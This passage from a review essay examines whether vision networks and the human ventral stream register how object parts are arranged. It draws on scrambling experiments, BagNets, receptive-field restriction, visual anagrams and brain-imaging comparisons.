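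Even for sketches, widening the base network's field beyond 47 pixels improved accuracy little. A square of that width covers 4.4% of the picture, about enough for the wheel of a car that fills the frame. Farahat and colleagues conclude that networks use arrangement to build features of intermediate size, and they found no sign that networks capture an object's global shape. Their explanation is that very large features are missing from many examples of a category, while very small ones turn up in too many other categories. That is plausible, but a plateau in accuracy only shows that labelling didn't need larger features, and a layer could still respond to them.

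### Scrambling ratios

ImageNet's intermediate result is an average over very different categories. To separate them, the researchers computed a scrambling ratio for each one:

scrambling ratio = F1 after global shuffling / F1 before

F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of a category's pictures the network finds with how often the network is right when it assigns that category. A ratio near 1 means shuffling hardly matters. They included only categories with an F1 above 0.75 before shuffling.

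For the 11-pixel base, the ratios ran from 0.05 to 0.91 on ImageNet and from 0.61 to 0.96 on Animals. A ratio of 0.05 would mean that a category's F1 fell from 0.80 to 0.04, for example. Rapeseed, brain coral and zebras were among the least sensitive categories, and water towers, electric locomotives and horse carts among the most sensitive. ImageNet has twenty times as many categories as Animals, so its ratios would be expected to span a wider range, but that probably doesn't explain why its minimum was 0.05 when the minimum on Animals was 0.61.

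The sensitive categories were highly sensitive only when the base network had small fields. They also gained most from larger fields. The network with 227-pixel fields did significantly better than all those with smaller fields on the 20 most sensitive categories, but it did not significantly beat the 95-pixel network on the 20 least sensitive. This fits the idea that larger fields help by capturing relations between small features, since the categories that need those relations benefit most.

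The choice of categories can therefore determine the result of a scrambling test. A block series with locomotives and water towers is much more likely to reveal composition than one with zebras. Farahat and colleagues suggest that this also explains why studies using silhouettes disagree about whether networks use shape. The six rearranged silhouettes in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* are too few to resolve this disagreement, although the networks in that study also did very badly when jagged edges replaced the smooth contours without changing the overall shape.

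The researchers also showed each network 400 pictures from each dataset, measured how differently it responded to every pair, and checked how well the small-field networks' differences matched those of the 227-pixel network. The match was worst for sketches and best for animals, and adding a follow-up network improved it, mostly for sketches. This comparison is less useful than the shuffles because the follow-up network widens the field and allows composition at the same time.

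### The smallest patch a network recognises

If networks rely on features of intermediate size, they should be able to recognize a picture from a fairly small piece of it. Farahat's group looked for such a piece by adapting a procedure that other researchers had used with people.

1. Start with a picture that the network labels correctly.
2. Cut four overlapping pieces from it, one from each corner, each 75% as wide and as high as the original.
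3. Enlarge each piece to 224 pixels and let the network label it.
4. Repeat with every piece that the network labels correctly. A piece is a smallest recognisable patch if the network labels it correctly but gets all four of its own pieces wrong.

After five rounds a piece is 53 pixels wide in the original picture, and after ten rounds only 13.

Networks with large receptive fields could recognise objects from smaller pieces than networks with small receptive fields could. The 227-pixel network could identify a zebra from its face or a patch of stripes, while the 11-pixel network needed more of the animal, especially in sketches. One explanation is that an 11-pixel feature, such as a short curve, occurs in many categories, so the network needs many such features, whereas a single larger feature can be enough to identify the object.

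Enlarging the pieces also puts small fields at a disadvantage. After three rounds, an 11-pixel field covers fewer than 5 pixels of the original picture, so the network's learned features no longer fit the enlarged lines. Comparing follow-up networks avoids most of this problem, because they all have very large fields. The small-field networks came closer to the 227-pixel one when the follow-up network read the vectors in their original positions, but not when it was trained on shuffled vectors. Smaller patches therefore seem to depend on combining features according to where they occur.

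The Animals results include many patches at the tenth round, but these are misleading because they come from categories that the networks tend to predict when they can't identify a picture.

### Networks that only collect local evidence

Brendel and Bethge (2019) introduced the method of restricting receptive fields in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*. They replaced most of the 3×3 filters in ResNet-50 with 1×1 filters, which limited the receptive fields to 9, 17 or 33 pixels across. The resulting BagNets score each patch separately, as evidence for or against every category, and average that evidence over the image, so five loose wheels count as stronger evidence for a bicycle than a complete bicycle with two wheels.

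BagNets still classify ImageNet pictures well. With 17-pixel receptive fields, they included the right label in their top five guesses for 80.5% of pictures, which is about as good as AlexNet, and with 33-pixel fields they did so for 87.6%. BagNets often identify the tench, a fish, by the fingers around it, because anglers like to hold it up for the camera.

This shows that a network can do well on ImageNet without combining distant parts. It doesn't show that the network leaves features within 33 pixels uncombined, or that ordinary networks work the same way, so Brendel and Bethge also tested ordinary networks. They covered patches of a picture one at a time and then all together. If hiding a wheel lowers the evidence for "car" by 2 and hiding a window lowers it by 1, hiding both should lower it by 3 unless the network combines the two parts. They correlated the sum of the separate drops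 with the joint drop and found few interactions in VGG16 between parts more than 30 pixels apart, but more in deeper networks. However, a correlation can miss some interactions, since it would still be perfect if the joint drop were always half the sum.

They also wanted to scramble images without changing how often each feature occurs, but this is difficult because receptive fields overlap. Instead, they synthesised images that match the originals in the statistics of hidden-layer features. VGG16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4% on these images. This result is partly guaranteed, because the synthesis matches the kind of feature that VGG16 uses, and the same method does not work for ResNets. Shuffling feature vectors inside the network does preserve how often each feature occurs, because it moves the vectors without changing them.

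A later test removed the local evidence that BagNets depend on. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, used pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square pieces, arranged, for example, as a wolf in one and an elephant in the other. A pair counts as correct only if the network labels both pictures correctly, and guessing among the nine categories gives about 1%. BagNets with 9-, 17- and 33-pixel fields scored 2.78%, 1.38% and 5.5%, though their top guess is right for 41 to 61% of ImageNet pictures. So the new edges where pieces meet were not enough for BagNets to identify the pictures reliably. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 16.67%, which suggests it makes some use of arrangement, but not much.

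Doshi and colleagues also restricted the reach of a trained network without retraining it. They used a self-supervised vision transformer that scored 61.11% on the picture pairs. In a vision transformer, each patch of the picture draws information from other patches through a step called attention, and they blocked some of these connections. Limiting attention to patches one or two steps away in a single block lowered the score sharply, most of all in the middle blocks. Allowing attention only to more distant patches made little or no difference. This is stronger evidence about a trained network than training a small-field version from scratch would provide. But the experiment used a transformer rather than a convolutional network, and blocking distant connections removes the content of distant patches as well as their arrangement.

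### What a network uses and what it needs

Farahat and colleagues' results have two limits for interpreting a scrambling gradient. They measured accuracy, so their results don't show how strongly any layer responds. They also retrained the follow-up network from scratch for each training arrangement, which shows what a network can learn from arrangement, but an already trained network may have learned something else.

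In *Analyzing the Dependency of ConvNets on Spatial Information*, Fan, Xian and colleagues (2020) shuffled the input to the last 30% of VGG16's convolutional layers and found that the difference can be large. They used CIFAR-100, a set of 32-pixel-wide images in 100 categories.

| Shuffled in training | Shuffled at test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 74.10% |
| No | Yes | 23.49% |
| Yes | Yes | 74.07% |
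| Yes | No | 73.74% |

The ordinary network relied on the arrangement of features in these layers, since it lost two thirds of its accuracy when they were shuffled at test time. But the task didn't require that arrangement, because a network trained with the shuffle did just as well. Here the permutation changed from one pass to the next, so the network could not learn to undo it.

The 23.49% figure probably overstates the role of arrangement, because Fan's group shuffled each filter's map separately, which also splits up features that belong to the same place, such as the colour and the edge of one door. The 74.07% figure is weak evidence about large pictures, because a 32-pixel-wide picture has shrunk to 2 × 2 positions by the last block of a standard VGG16, leaving little arrangement to lose. On full-size ImageNet pictures, the group could shuffle only about the last 6% of ResNet-50's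 layers before accuracy fell by more than a percentage point.

Arrangement is more useful for some other tasks, such as recognising faces. *Deep convolutional neural networks are sensitive to face configuration* reports that two networks trained to recognise faces detected changes in facial layout as well as in the features themselves. Faces have the same parts, so it makes sense that networks would learn to use the positions of those parts to tell people apart.

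In *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014) tested how much shuffling features harms recognition at different depths. They shuffled whole feature vectors in an AlexNet-type network, with a new permutation for every picture, and used linear classifiers to recognise 20 categories. The scores are mean average precision, from 0 to 100.

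| Convolutional layer | In place | Shuffled | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.1 | 15.1 | 40% |
| 2 | 45.3 | 32.9 | 27% |
| 3 | 50.7 | 41.0 | 19% |
| 4 | 54.5 | 45.2 | 17% |
| 5 | 65.6 | 59.5 | 9% |

The loss from shuffling feature vectors shrinks with depth, whereas people expect the effect of scrambling images to grow with depth. These patterns are compatible because a deep vector already describes a large patch, and shuffling the vectors leaves everything inside that patch intact. This holds whether the vector describes a wheel below a window or just a wheel and a window somewhere in the patch. A gradient from feature shuffling is therefore no easier to interpret than one from image scrambling, unless the experimenter also controls receptive field size and training.

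### A crossed design for one layer

An experimenter could settle the question for a particular layer by independently varying its weights, its field size and the kind of scrambling, and measuring its mean activation after rectification. The layer could have three-by-three filters and take the feature map of a frozen base network as input.

- **Weights.** Use a fully trained network, a trained base with random weights in the target layer, and a fully random network. Laskar and colleagues used the same combination of trained and random layers for textures.
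- **Field size.** Use bases with 11-pixel and 47-pixel fields. Their vectors lie 8 pixels apart, so the target units have fields of 27 and 63 pixels.
- **Scrambling.** Show the picture intact, show it in shuffled 56-pixel squares, or shuffle the feature vectors that the target layer reads.

Shuffling vectors over the whole map would not be enough, because it scatters the parts of a car, so even a jumble detector, which responds to wheels and windows in any order, would have fewer of them together in its window. The experimenter should therefore also shuffle inside the window, by rearranging the nine vectors that a filter reads at one position, recording the response, and restoring the original map before moving to the next position. This keeps the contents of the window and the size of the field the same.

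Scrambling the nine feature vectors doesn't change the response of a jumble detector that gives all nine places equal weight. Another unit might respond only to a window vector at the top centre and a wheel vector at the bottom centre. If one of each is present, scrambling reduces that unit's response to an average of 1/9 × 1/8, or 1.4%, of its original value. In a block series, these two kinds of unit can have almost identical curves.

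If receptive field size were the only factor, this shuffle would cause no loss, because rearranging the inputs of random filters does not change their average response. Scrambling the image in 56-pixel squares, however, can produce a difference between the two bases even without any composition in the target layer, because it leaves 29% of the 27-pixel fields uncut but none of the 63-pixel fields.

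| Result for the trained target layer | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Image scrambling lowers the response, more so with larger fields, but shuffling inside the window does not | Damage to patches explains the loss, and the layer does not depend on how its inputs are arranged |
| Shuffling inside the window lowers the response with both bases, but not when the layer's weights are random | Training has made the layer compose features |
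| Shuffling inside the window lowers the response only with the 11-pixel base | The layer composes small features, and a base with larger fields may already have done that work |
| Shuffling inside the window lowers the response only with the 47-pixel base | The layer composes larger parts but not small features |
| Shuffling the whole map lowers the response, but shuffling inside the window does not | The layer needs certain features close together, in any order |
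| Random weights in the target layer give the same loss | The loss comes from the design or the procedure, not from what the layer learned |
| Nothing lowers the response | The layer tolerates scrambling, or gains in some units cancel losses in others |

The fully random network shows whether image scrambling changes responses even without training. This comparison is important, particularly for early layers. According to a chapter title in Farahat's *On the predictive and explanative roles of deep neural networks in neuroscience* (2025), sufficiently complex random-weight networks predict responses well in early visual cortex but not in late visual cortex.

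For the image condition, it would help to add pictures whose squares are rotated in place, a manipulation from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. Rotation breaks the contours between squares but keeps each square in its position. If rotation lowers the response as much as shuffling does, the positions of the squares probably matter little.

Overlapping receptive fields are the main weakness of the design. In the 47-pixel base, the fields of neighbouring vectors overlap by 39 pixels in width, so rearranging the vectors produces combinations that no picture could create, and a filter might respond less just because of this. Filters with gaps, which read every sixth vector, would avoid the overlap but widen the target field to 143 pixels. The 11-pixel base has much less overlap, so its result is easier to interpret. Restricting the fields also means training new networks,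 which may learn different features, so each version needs several training runs.

Part of the design needs no new training. In VGG16, every convolutional layer after the first reads three-by-three windows of an earlier map, so an experimenter can shuffle inside those windows in twelve layers of an existing network and repeat the test with random weights in each layer. A loss would be only suggestive, because neighbouring fields in VGG16 overlap heavily. Finding no loss in any of a layer's units would be more informative, since it would then be hard to argue that the layer composes its inputs.

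## Whether deep layers register how fragments are arranged

Another way to test for arrangement is to keep recognisable pieces of an object intact and change only which pieces appear or where they are. The experimenter must choose how large the pieces are. A short edge appears in almost every photograph, so it is little help in identifying a car, but a piece containing most of one car matches hardly any other car.

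### The most informative size

Ullman, Vidal-Naquet and Sali (2002), in *Visual features of intermediate complexity and their use in classification*, calculated the best size for faces and cars. They cut more than 10,000 rectangular pieces from their pictures and searched for each piece in every picture of a collection. For each piece they then worked out how much finding it, or failing to find it, reduces the uncertainty about whether the picture shows a face. This reduction is the mutual information between the class C and the fragment F:

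I(C, F) = H(C) − H(C|F)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Ullman's group assumed that 5% of pictures contain a face, which makes H(C) 0.286 bits. No fragment can provide more than that. The table gives three invented fragments.

| Fragment | Share of faces that contain it | Share of other pictures that contain it | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short curve of an eyelid | 95% | 50% | 0.034 bits |
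| Eye with its eyebrow | 70% | 2% | 0.125 bits |
| Most of one person's face | 10% | 0% | 0.022 bits |

An image fragment showing the curve of an eyelid matches nearly every face, but also half of all other images. A fragment showing most of one person's face is conclusive evidence of a face when it matches, but it fails to match nine faces in ten. A fragment showing an eye with its eyebrow distinguishes faces from other images far better than either, because it is fairly common in faces and rare elsewhere.

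The real fragments behaved the same way. The most informative ones typically covered 11% of the object's area, which for a square fragment is about a third of the object's width, though the best size varied a lot from place to place. The best face fragment provided 0.20 bits of information. Ullman and colleagues also built face detectors from fragments of different sizes. The detector with the best fragments found 95.6% of faces with no false alarms. The one with fragments a third of that size found 97% but also falsely detected faces in 30.4% of the other pictures, and the one with fragments covering a third of the face found only 39%.

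Farahat's group attributed the plateau in their networks' accuracy to the same trade-off. Under this trade-off, training a network to label pictures favors learning the parts of objects but does not particularly favor learning how those parts fit together.

The detector's response to scrambled faces is more relevant to the scrambling gradient. For each type of fragment, such as the hairline, the detector takes the best match within a region a quarter the size of the object, then adds up the evidence from all types. It does not explicitly record how the fragments are arranged relative to each other. Yet when Ullman and colleagues cut faces into 2 × 2, 4 × 4 and 8 × 8 pieces and shuffled them, the detector's response fell as the pieces got smaller.

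The scrambling curve falls mainly because the cuts destroy the fragments. If a fragment is a third as wide as the face, a 2 × 2 grid leaves it whole in only about one position in four, and a 4 × 4 grid always cuts it. The fragments also overlap and come in several sizes, so a large one often spans the junction between two small ones and is lost when they separate. Shifting the whole face by a similar distance had a smaller effect. So a system that only collects evidence from fragments can produce a falling scrambling curve.

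Arrangement does matter inside each fragment. An eye fragment is made of simpler pieces in particular places, and it would not match the same pieces rearranged. Similarly, each feature in a network layer could depend strictly on the arrangement of its own parts, while the layer's response hardly depends on where the features are relative to each other.

### Informative fragments in object areas

In *Class information predicts activation by object fragments in human object areas* (2008), Lerner, Epshtein and colleagues showed people fragments that were informative about an object's class, and uninformative fragments with similar low-level properties. V1 responded about equally to both, but object areas, including the lateral occipital region, responded more strongly to the informative ones.

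That difference is good support for the fragment interpretation of the 1998 results, since neither contrast nor edges can easily explain it. But each fragment appeared alone, so there was no arrangement of parts to detect. A region that responds to wheels and windows in any order would also respond more to a wheel than to an uninformative patch of door.

### A real object among its scrambles

In *Texture-like representation of objects in human visual cortex* (2022), Jagadeesh and Gardner varied the complexity of features and their arrangement independently, which block scrambling can't do.

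They scrambled the images with a newer method, related to the Portilla–Simoncelli method, that matches the correlations between a trained convolutional network's feature maps instead of the statistics of fixed filters. The experimenter chooses two settings.

- **Which layers to match.** Matching only early layers preserves edges and colours. Adding deeper layers also preserves complex features such as eyes or wheels.
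- **The size of the regions to match.** If one region covers the whole picture, a wheel can end up anywhere. If the picture is divided into smaller regions, each with its own statistics, the wheel has to stay close to its original place.

People then saw a photograph of an object alongside two scrambles with similar features and chose the odd one out. They easily picked the photograph, even when the scrambles contained complex features.

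Jagadeesh and Gardner gave the same task to "observer models", which compare the patterns of response to the three pictures and choose the picture least like the other two. The responses came from fMRI scans of category-selective cortex (regions that respond most to a particular category, such as faces), a model of macaque inferior temporal cortex, and convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. None of the observer models could identify the real object. Noise in the scans probably doesn't explain this, because the same models could predict how well people sort pictures into categories.

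This seriously challenges the composition account. If a deep layer had many units that respond only to wheels *below* windows, a photograph of a car would activate them and a scrambled version would not, so the layer should respond differently to the two images. Category-selective cortex lies near the top of the ventral stream, where features should be the most fully composed.

The result for the networks is weaker evidence than the result for the brain. The scrambles match the photograph on features of a trained convolutional network, and networks trained on the same pictures tend to learn similar features. Some of the networks' failure to tell the scrambles from the photograph therefore comes from how the images were made. This doesn't apply to the cortex, because the images weren't made from cortical responses.

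#### What an odd-one-out task can miss

An observer model can also fail when a layer is highly sensitive to arrangement. The two scrambles differ from each other as well as from the photograph because each puts the features in different places. The distances in this table are invented, and a larger distance means the patterns are less similar.

| Layer | Photograph to each scramble | Scramble to scramble | Choice |
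|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores arrangement | 0.1 | 0.1 | Chance |
| Reacts equally to any rearrangement | 0.6 | 0.6 | Chance |
| Responds differently to the real object | 0.6 | 0.1 | Correct |

Failing the task rules out only the last kind of layer. An experimenter who claims that a layer is insensitive to arrangement also has to show that the two scrambles are close together in that layer compared with, for instance, two different objects.

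I would not rescue the composition account this way, though.

 The account predicts that training favours the arrangements found in photographs, so a composing layer should treat a real car differently from two jumbles.

### How people could still find the object

People succeed at the task, so their brains must register the arrangement somewhere. Jagadeesh and Gardner found that category-selective cortex contains this information, but that comparing whole patterns does not reveal it. Weighting the responses separately for each image, instead of equally, made the result more sensitive to the natural arrangement. They propose that this cortex provides a stock of texture-like features rather than explicit representations of objects, and that later stages can combine these features in new ways to learn and recognise new categories.

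An unweighted comparison of a layer's units can easily miss information about how fragments are arranged. Suppose a layer has 10,000 units whose responses vary independently from picture to picture, with a standard deviation of 1, and ten of them also respond more strongly to the real object, by 3 standard deviations. The squared distance is then about 20,000 between two scrambles and about 20,090 between the photograph and a scramble. These distances vary randomly by around 280, so an observer model would pick out the photograph only about 44% of the time, against 33% for guessing. If the model used only the ten useful units, the distances would be about 20 and 110, and it would almost always be right.

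The weights are the weak point of this proposal. Someone who sees an unfamiliar object has no weights prepared for that image, and with enough voxels a flexible weighting can separate almost any two sets of patterns. Jagadeesh (2022), in *Texture and object representation for human visual perception*, suggests that attention and engagement in a task select and combine features. That would explain why the arrangement is hard to find in responses not weighted for the task, but not how attention selects the right features for a new object.

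Recordings from macaques suggest the same. *Texture bias in primate ventral visual cortex* varied the shape, texture and pose of objects independently while recording from the inferior temporal cortex. The neurons' responses grouped the pictures by texture more than by shape, about as much as artificial networks did, so any computation that favours shape may happen further downstream. This also fits Wang and Ponce's work on the posterior part of the same region, where they found motifs that textures and objects can share.

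### Two objects from the same sixteen squares

The visual anagrams of Doshi and colleagues avoid unnatural scrambled images because both arrangements of the sixteen squares show an object. An earlier method by Nicholas Baker and James Elder cut silhouettes in half and flipped the bottom half, which leaves a symmetrical shape unchanged.

Doshi's group made the anagrams with a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into a picture in many small steps. At each step, the model predicts how to make the picture more like a wolf, for example, and how to make the same squares, in their other arrangement, more like an elephant. The program moves the second prediction back into the first arrangement and combines the two before taking the next step, so that the finished squares show a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other.

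The test has 72 pairs, drawn from nine kinds of animal. A network that ignored arrangement completely would give both pictures in a pair the same label, so it could label half of the pictures correctly and still score zero, because a pair counts only if both labels are right.

| Network | Type and training | Pairs correct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-33 | Convolutional, labels, small fields | 4 | 5.5% |
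| ResNet-50 | Convolutional, labels | 12 | 16.67% |
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer, labels | 17 | 23.61% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | Transformer, pictures without labels | 44 | 61.11% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Transformer, pictures with text | 56 | 77.78% |

The best of the 86 networks scored close to people, who saw each picture for only three quarters of a second before visual noise replaced it. Accuracy on ordinary photographs doesn't explain the differences between the networks' scores. The SigLIP transformer and the transformer trained on labels have nearly the same ImageNet accuracy (74.96% and 76.35%), but SigLIP solved more than three times as many pairs.

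Training seems to matter more than the choice between convolution and attention. ResNet-50 and the transformer trained on labels differ by only five pairs, which could easily be due to chance. The highest-scoring networks are all transformers, but they were also trained on far more images and with different objectives. A fair test of convolution would need convolutional networks trained the same way as DINOv2 and SigLIP.

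Making networks favour shape over texture raised their anagram scores only modestly, if at all. Researchers usually measure this preference with conflicting pictures, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. Training on pictures with altered textures, training against deliberately misleading changes, and keeping only the most active units in each layer all increased the preference for shape. But a network can favour the cat's outline simply because it has become worse at using texture, and it may recognise that outline from a single part, such as an ear.

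#### Seams and trimmed squares

BagNets score low even though many of their fields cross a seam, which is good evidence that local features at the seams are not enough to solve an anagram. The pictures are 256 pixels wide and each square is 64 pixels wide, so by the uncut-field formula, three quarters of BagNet-33's 33-pixel fields contain parts of at least two squares.

The two pictures are slightly mismatched because the experimenters cropped each one to its central 224 pixels before showing it to a network. This removes a quarter of every square along an edge and 44% of every square in a corner. A square in the corner of the wolf may be in the middle of the elephant, where the network sees more of it. The very low BagNet scores suggest that this difference provides little useful information.

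### Where in the network the arrangement matters

Doshi and colleagues also followed the anagrams through the layers. They compared the responses to three kinds of picture pair, with 60 pairs of each:

- the same squares showing different animals;
- different squares showing different animals;
- different squares showing the same animal.

EVA-CLIP G/14 is a large transformer trained on pictures and text, and it scored 77.78%. In its early layers, two pictures were more similar if they shared squares. Showing the same animal began to increase similarity just past the middle of the network, and sharing squares had no effect by the last layers. In ResNet-50, sharing squares increased similarity more than sharing a category did in every layer, and category had only a slight effect in the last layer.

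This result comes closest to answering the question directly for an ordinary convolutional network. It counts against the composition account, because depth alone did not turn a representation of pieces into one of whole animals. However, this comparison too could miss a small group of units that depend on arrangement, because it weights all units equally.

Interventions give stronger evidence than similarity measurements, but so far only for transformers. Limiting attention to nearby patches hurt DINOv2 most in the middle blocks. It had less effect on the transformer trained on labels, which was already poor at recognising the anagrams. Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2026) conclude in *When Models See Wholes* that the middle blocks are necessary for recognising the anagrams.

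#### Keeping track of position

The group's later work examines what those blocks exchange. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) splits the response to each patch of a picture into three parts:

response = overall average + effect of position + content

Suppose one number in the response averages 5 over all pictures and positions, and 7 over all pictures at the top left. The effect of the top-left position is then +2. If the number is 10 for the top-left patch of a particular photograph, the remaining +3 is content, which depends on what the photograph shows there.

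The researchers applied this analysis to 5,000 photographs in DINOv2 and in a transformer trained on labels, each with twelve blocks. In DINOv2, the position effects kept the layout of a flat grid throughout the network, so neighbouring patches stayed neighbours. In the label-trained transformer, the grid had collapsed almost to a line by the fifth layer. The content also changed steadily from layer to layer in DINOv2, but much less in the label-trained transformer. The researchers interpret this to mean that DINOv2 places an eye in the context of a face, while the label-trained transformer mostly refines its representation of the eye.

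They also measured what determines how strongly one patch draws on another. In both networks it was mainly the patches' content, but DINOv2 relied more than the other network on combinations of content and position. A network needs such combinations to treat a wheel below a window differently from a wheel above one.

This is a plausible mechanism, though two networks are a small sample, and they differ in more than their ability to solve anagrams. The collapse of the grid is also incomplete, since a simple classifier could still identify a patch's position about 20% of the time in the deepest layers of both networks, when guessing would succeed less than 1% of the time. Convolutional networks have no position signal added to each patch, so it is unclear how much of this applies to them.

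### Textures and the match with the brain

If object areas and deep layers both represent mainly which features are present, that could explain why networks predict brain activity so well. Loke, Soerensen and colleagues tested this in *Deep Neural Networks Are Predictive of Neural Data Through Textures* (2024) using electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity from the scalp. They used 200 photographs, a synthetic texture made from each photograph, and a version of each with the background removed. All 57 participants saw each of the 600 pictures 20 times, for a tenth of a second at a time.

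The researchers calculated how much the EEG response differed between pictures, and did the same for the layers of five networks: AlexNet, VGG16, ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. They fitted the network differences to the EEG differences, then tested the fit on 15 other people and 100 other pictures. When people looked at the original photographs, features computed from the photographs predicted their responses only slightly better than features computed from the textures. For all five networks, the match with people was closest when the people were looking at textures.

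Loke and colleagues conclude that networks predict EEG responses largely because both are sensitive to texture. That finding is fairly narrow. They confined their textures to the three-pixel-wide receptive field of VGG-19's first convolutional layer, so the shared information may be quite simple. They also showed the pictures in rapid succession, which left little time for slower processing of an object's shape.

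*Shared texture-like representations, not global form, underlie deep neural network alignment* (2026) argues more broadly that texture explains the match between networks and human visual processing. It starts from the observation that networks that recognize objects better don't reliably predict neural responses better. This would be expected if the improvement came from something the measured responses hardly reflect. But a match through texture shows only what a network and a brain have in common, and either could also represent arrangement in a way the other does not.

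### Whether the findings conflict

The two main studies largely agree about ordinary convolutional networks. Jagadeesh and Gardner's networks did not distinguish a real object from its scrambles, and in the other study ResNet-50 solved only a sixth of the anagrams. The apparent conflict comes mostly from transformers trained in other ways.

These results are also compatible with the texture experiments on AlexNet and VGG-19, in which trained layers responded more to textures than to noise. A layer can only do this if it is sensitive to how edges are arranged within a small area. A scramble that matches deep features keeps these local arrangements and only moves them, so a layer can respond strongly to both the photograph and the scramble. The V4 recordings are harder to reconcile with these results, because there even light scrambling removed much of what distinguishes one photograph from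 another.

What counts as a feature also changes with depth. A wheel is an arrangement of curves for an early layer and a single feature for a later one. Experimenters should therefore measure the distance over which each layer registers arrangement, and could do so by varying the size of the matched regions in Jagadeesh and Gardner's method.

ResNet-50 may score poorly partly because it averages each feature map over all positions just before its final layer. The final layer therefore receives information that a trunk is present but not where it is, so arrangement can affect the label only if earlier units have combined the parts. A classifier trained on the last feature maps with their 7 × 7 positions intact could show whether they encode arrangement, as long as the experimenter tests it on anagrams made from squares not used in training.

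Convolutional networks can learn to use relations between separate pieces when a task requires it. Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez (2025), in *A feedforward mechanism for human-like contour integration*, fine-tuned convolutional networks to detect contours made of separate edge fragments, and the networks learned to link the fragments much as people do. John (2025), in *AI Vision Models Can Mimic a Key Step*, reports that the networks did best after training on gently curved contours, which people also detect most easily. A contour is much simpler than a car, but the result suggests that convolution does not prevent networks from learning such relations and that training on ordinary labels does too little to encourage it.

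Even the best networks may not use overall shape as people do. ABC Color's *La inteligencia artificial no es tan buena como los humanos* (2026) describes an experiment that compared people with more than 200 networks on pictures with separately altered overall shape, internal parts and texture. The networks did worse than people whenever only the overall shape could identify the object. This is consistent with the high anagram scores, because an anagram still contains fur, eyes and other parts that a network can use once it registers where they are.

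All of these experiments measure labels, similarities or predictions of brain activity, not the mean activation that a scrambling gradient uses. Anagrams could be used to measure it by adding a third arrangement of the same sixteen squares that shows no object. If a layer responds equally to all three arrangements, its average response does not depend on whether the squares form an animal. A weaker response to the meaningless arrangement would be harder to interpret, because its squares don't join smoothly. Drawing the same grid lines over all three pictures would hide most of that difference.
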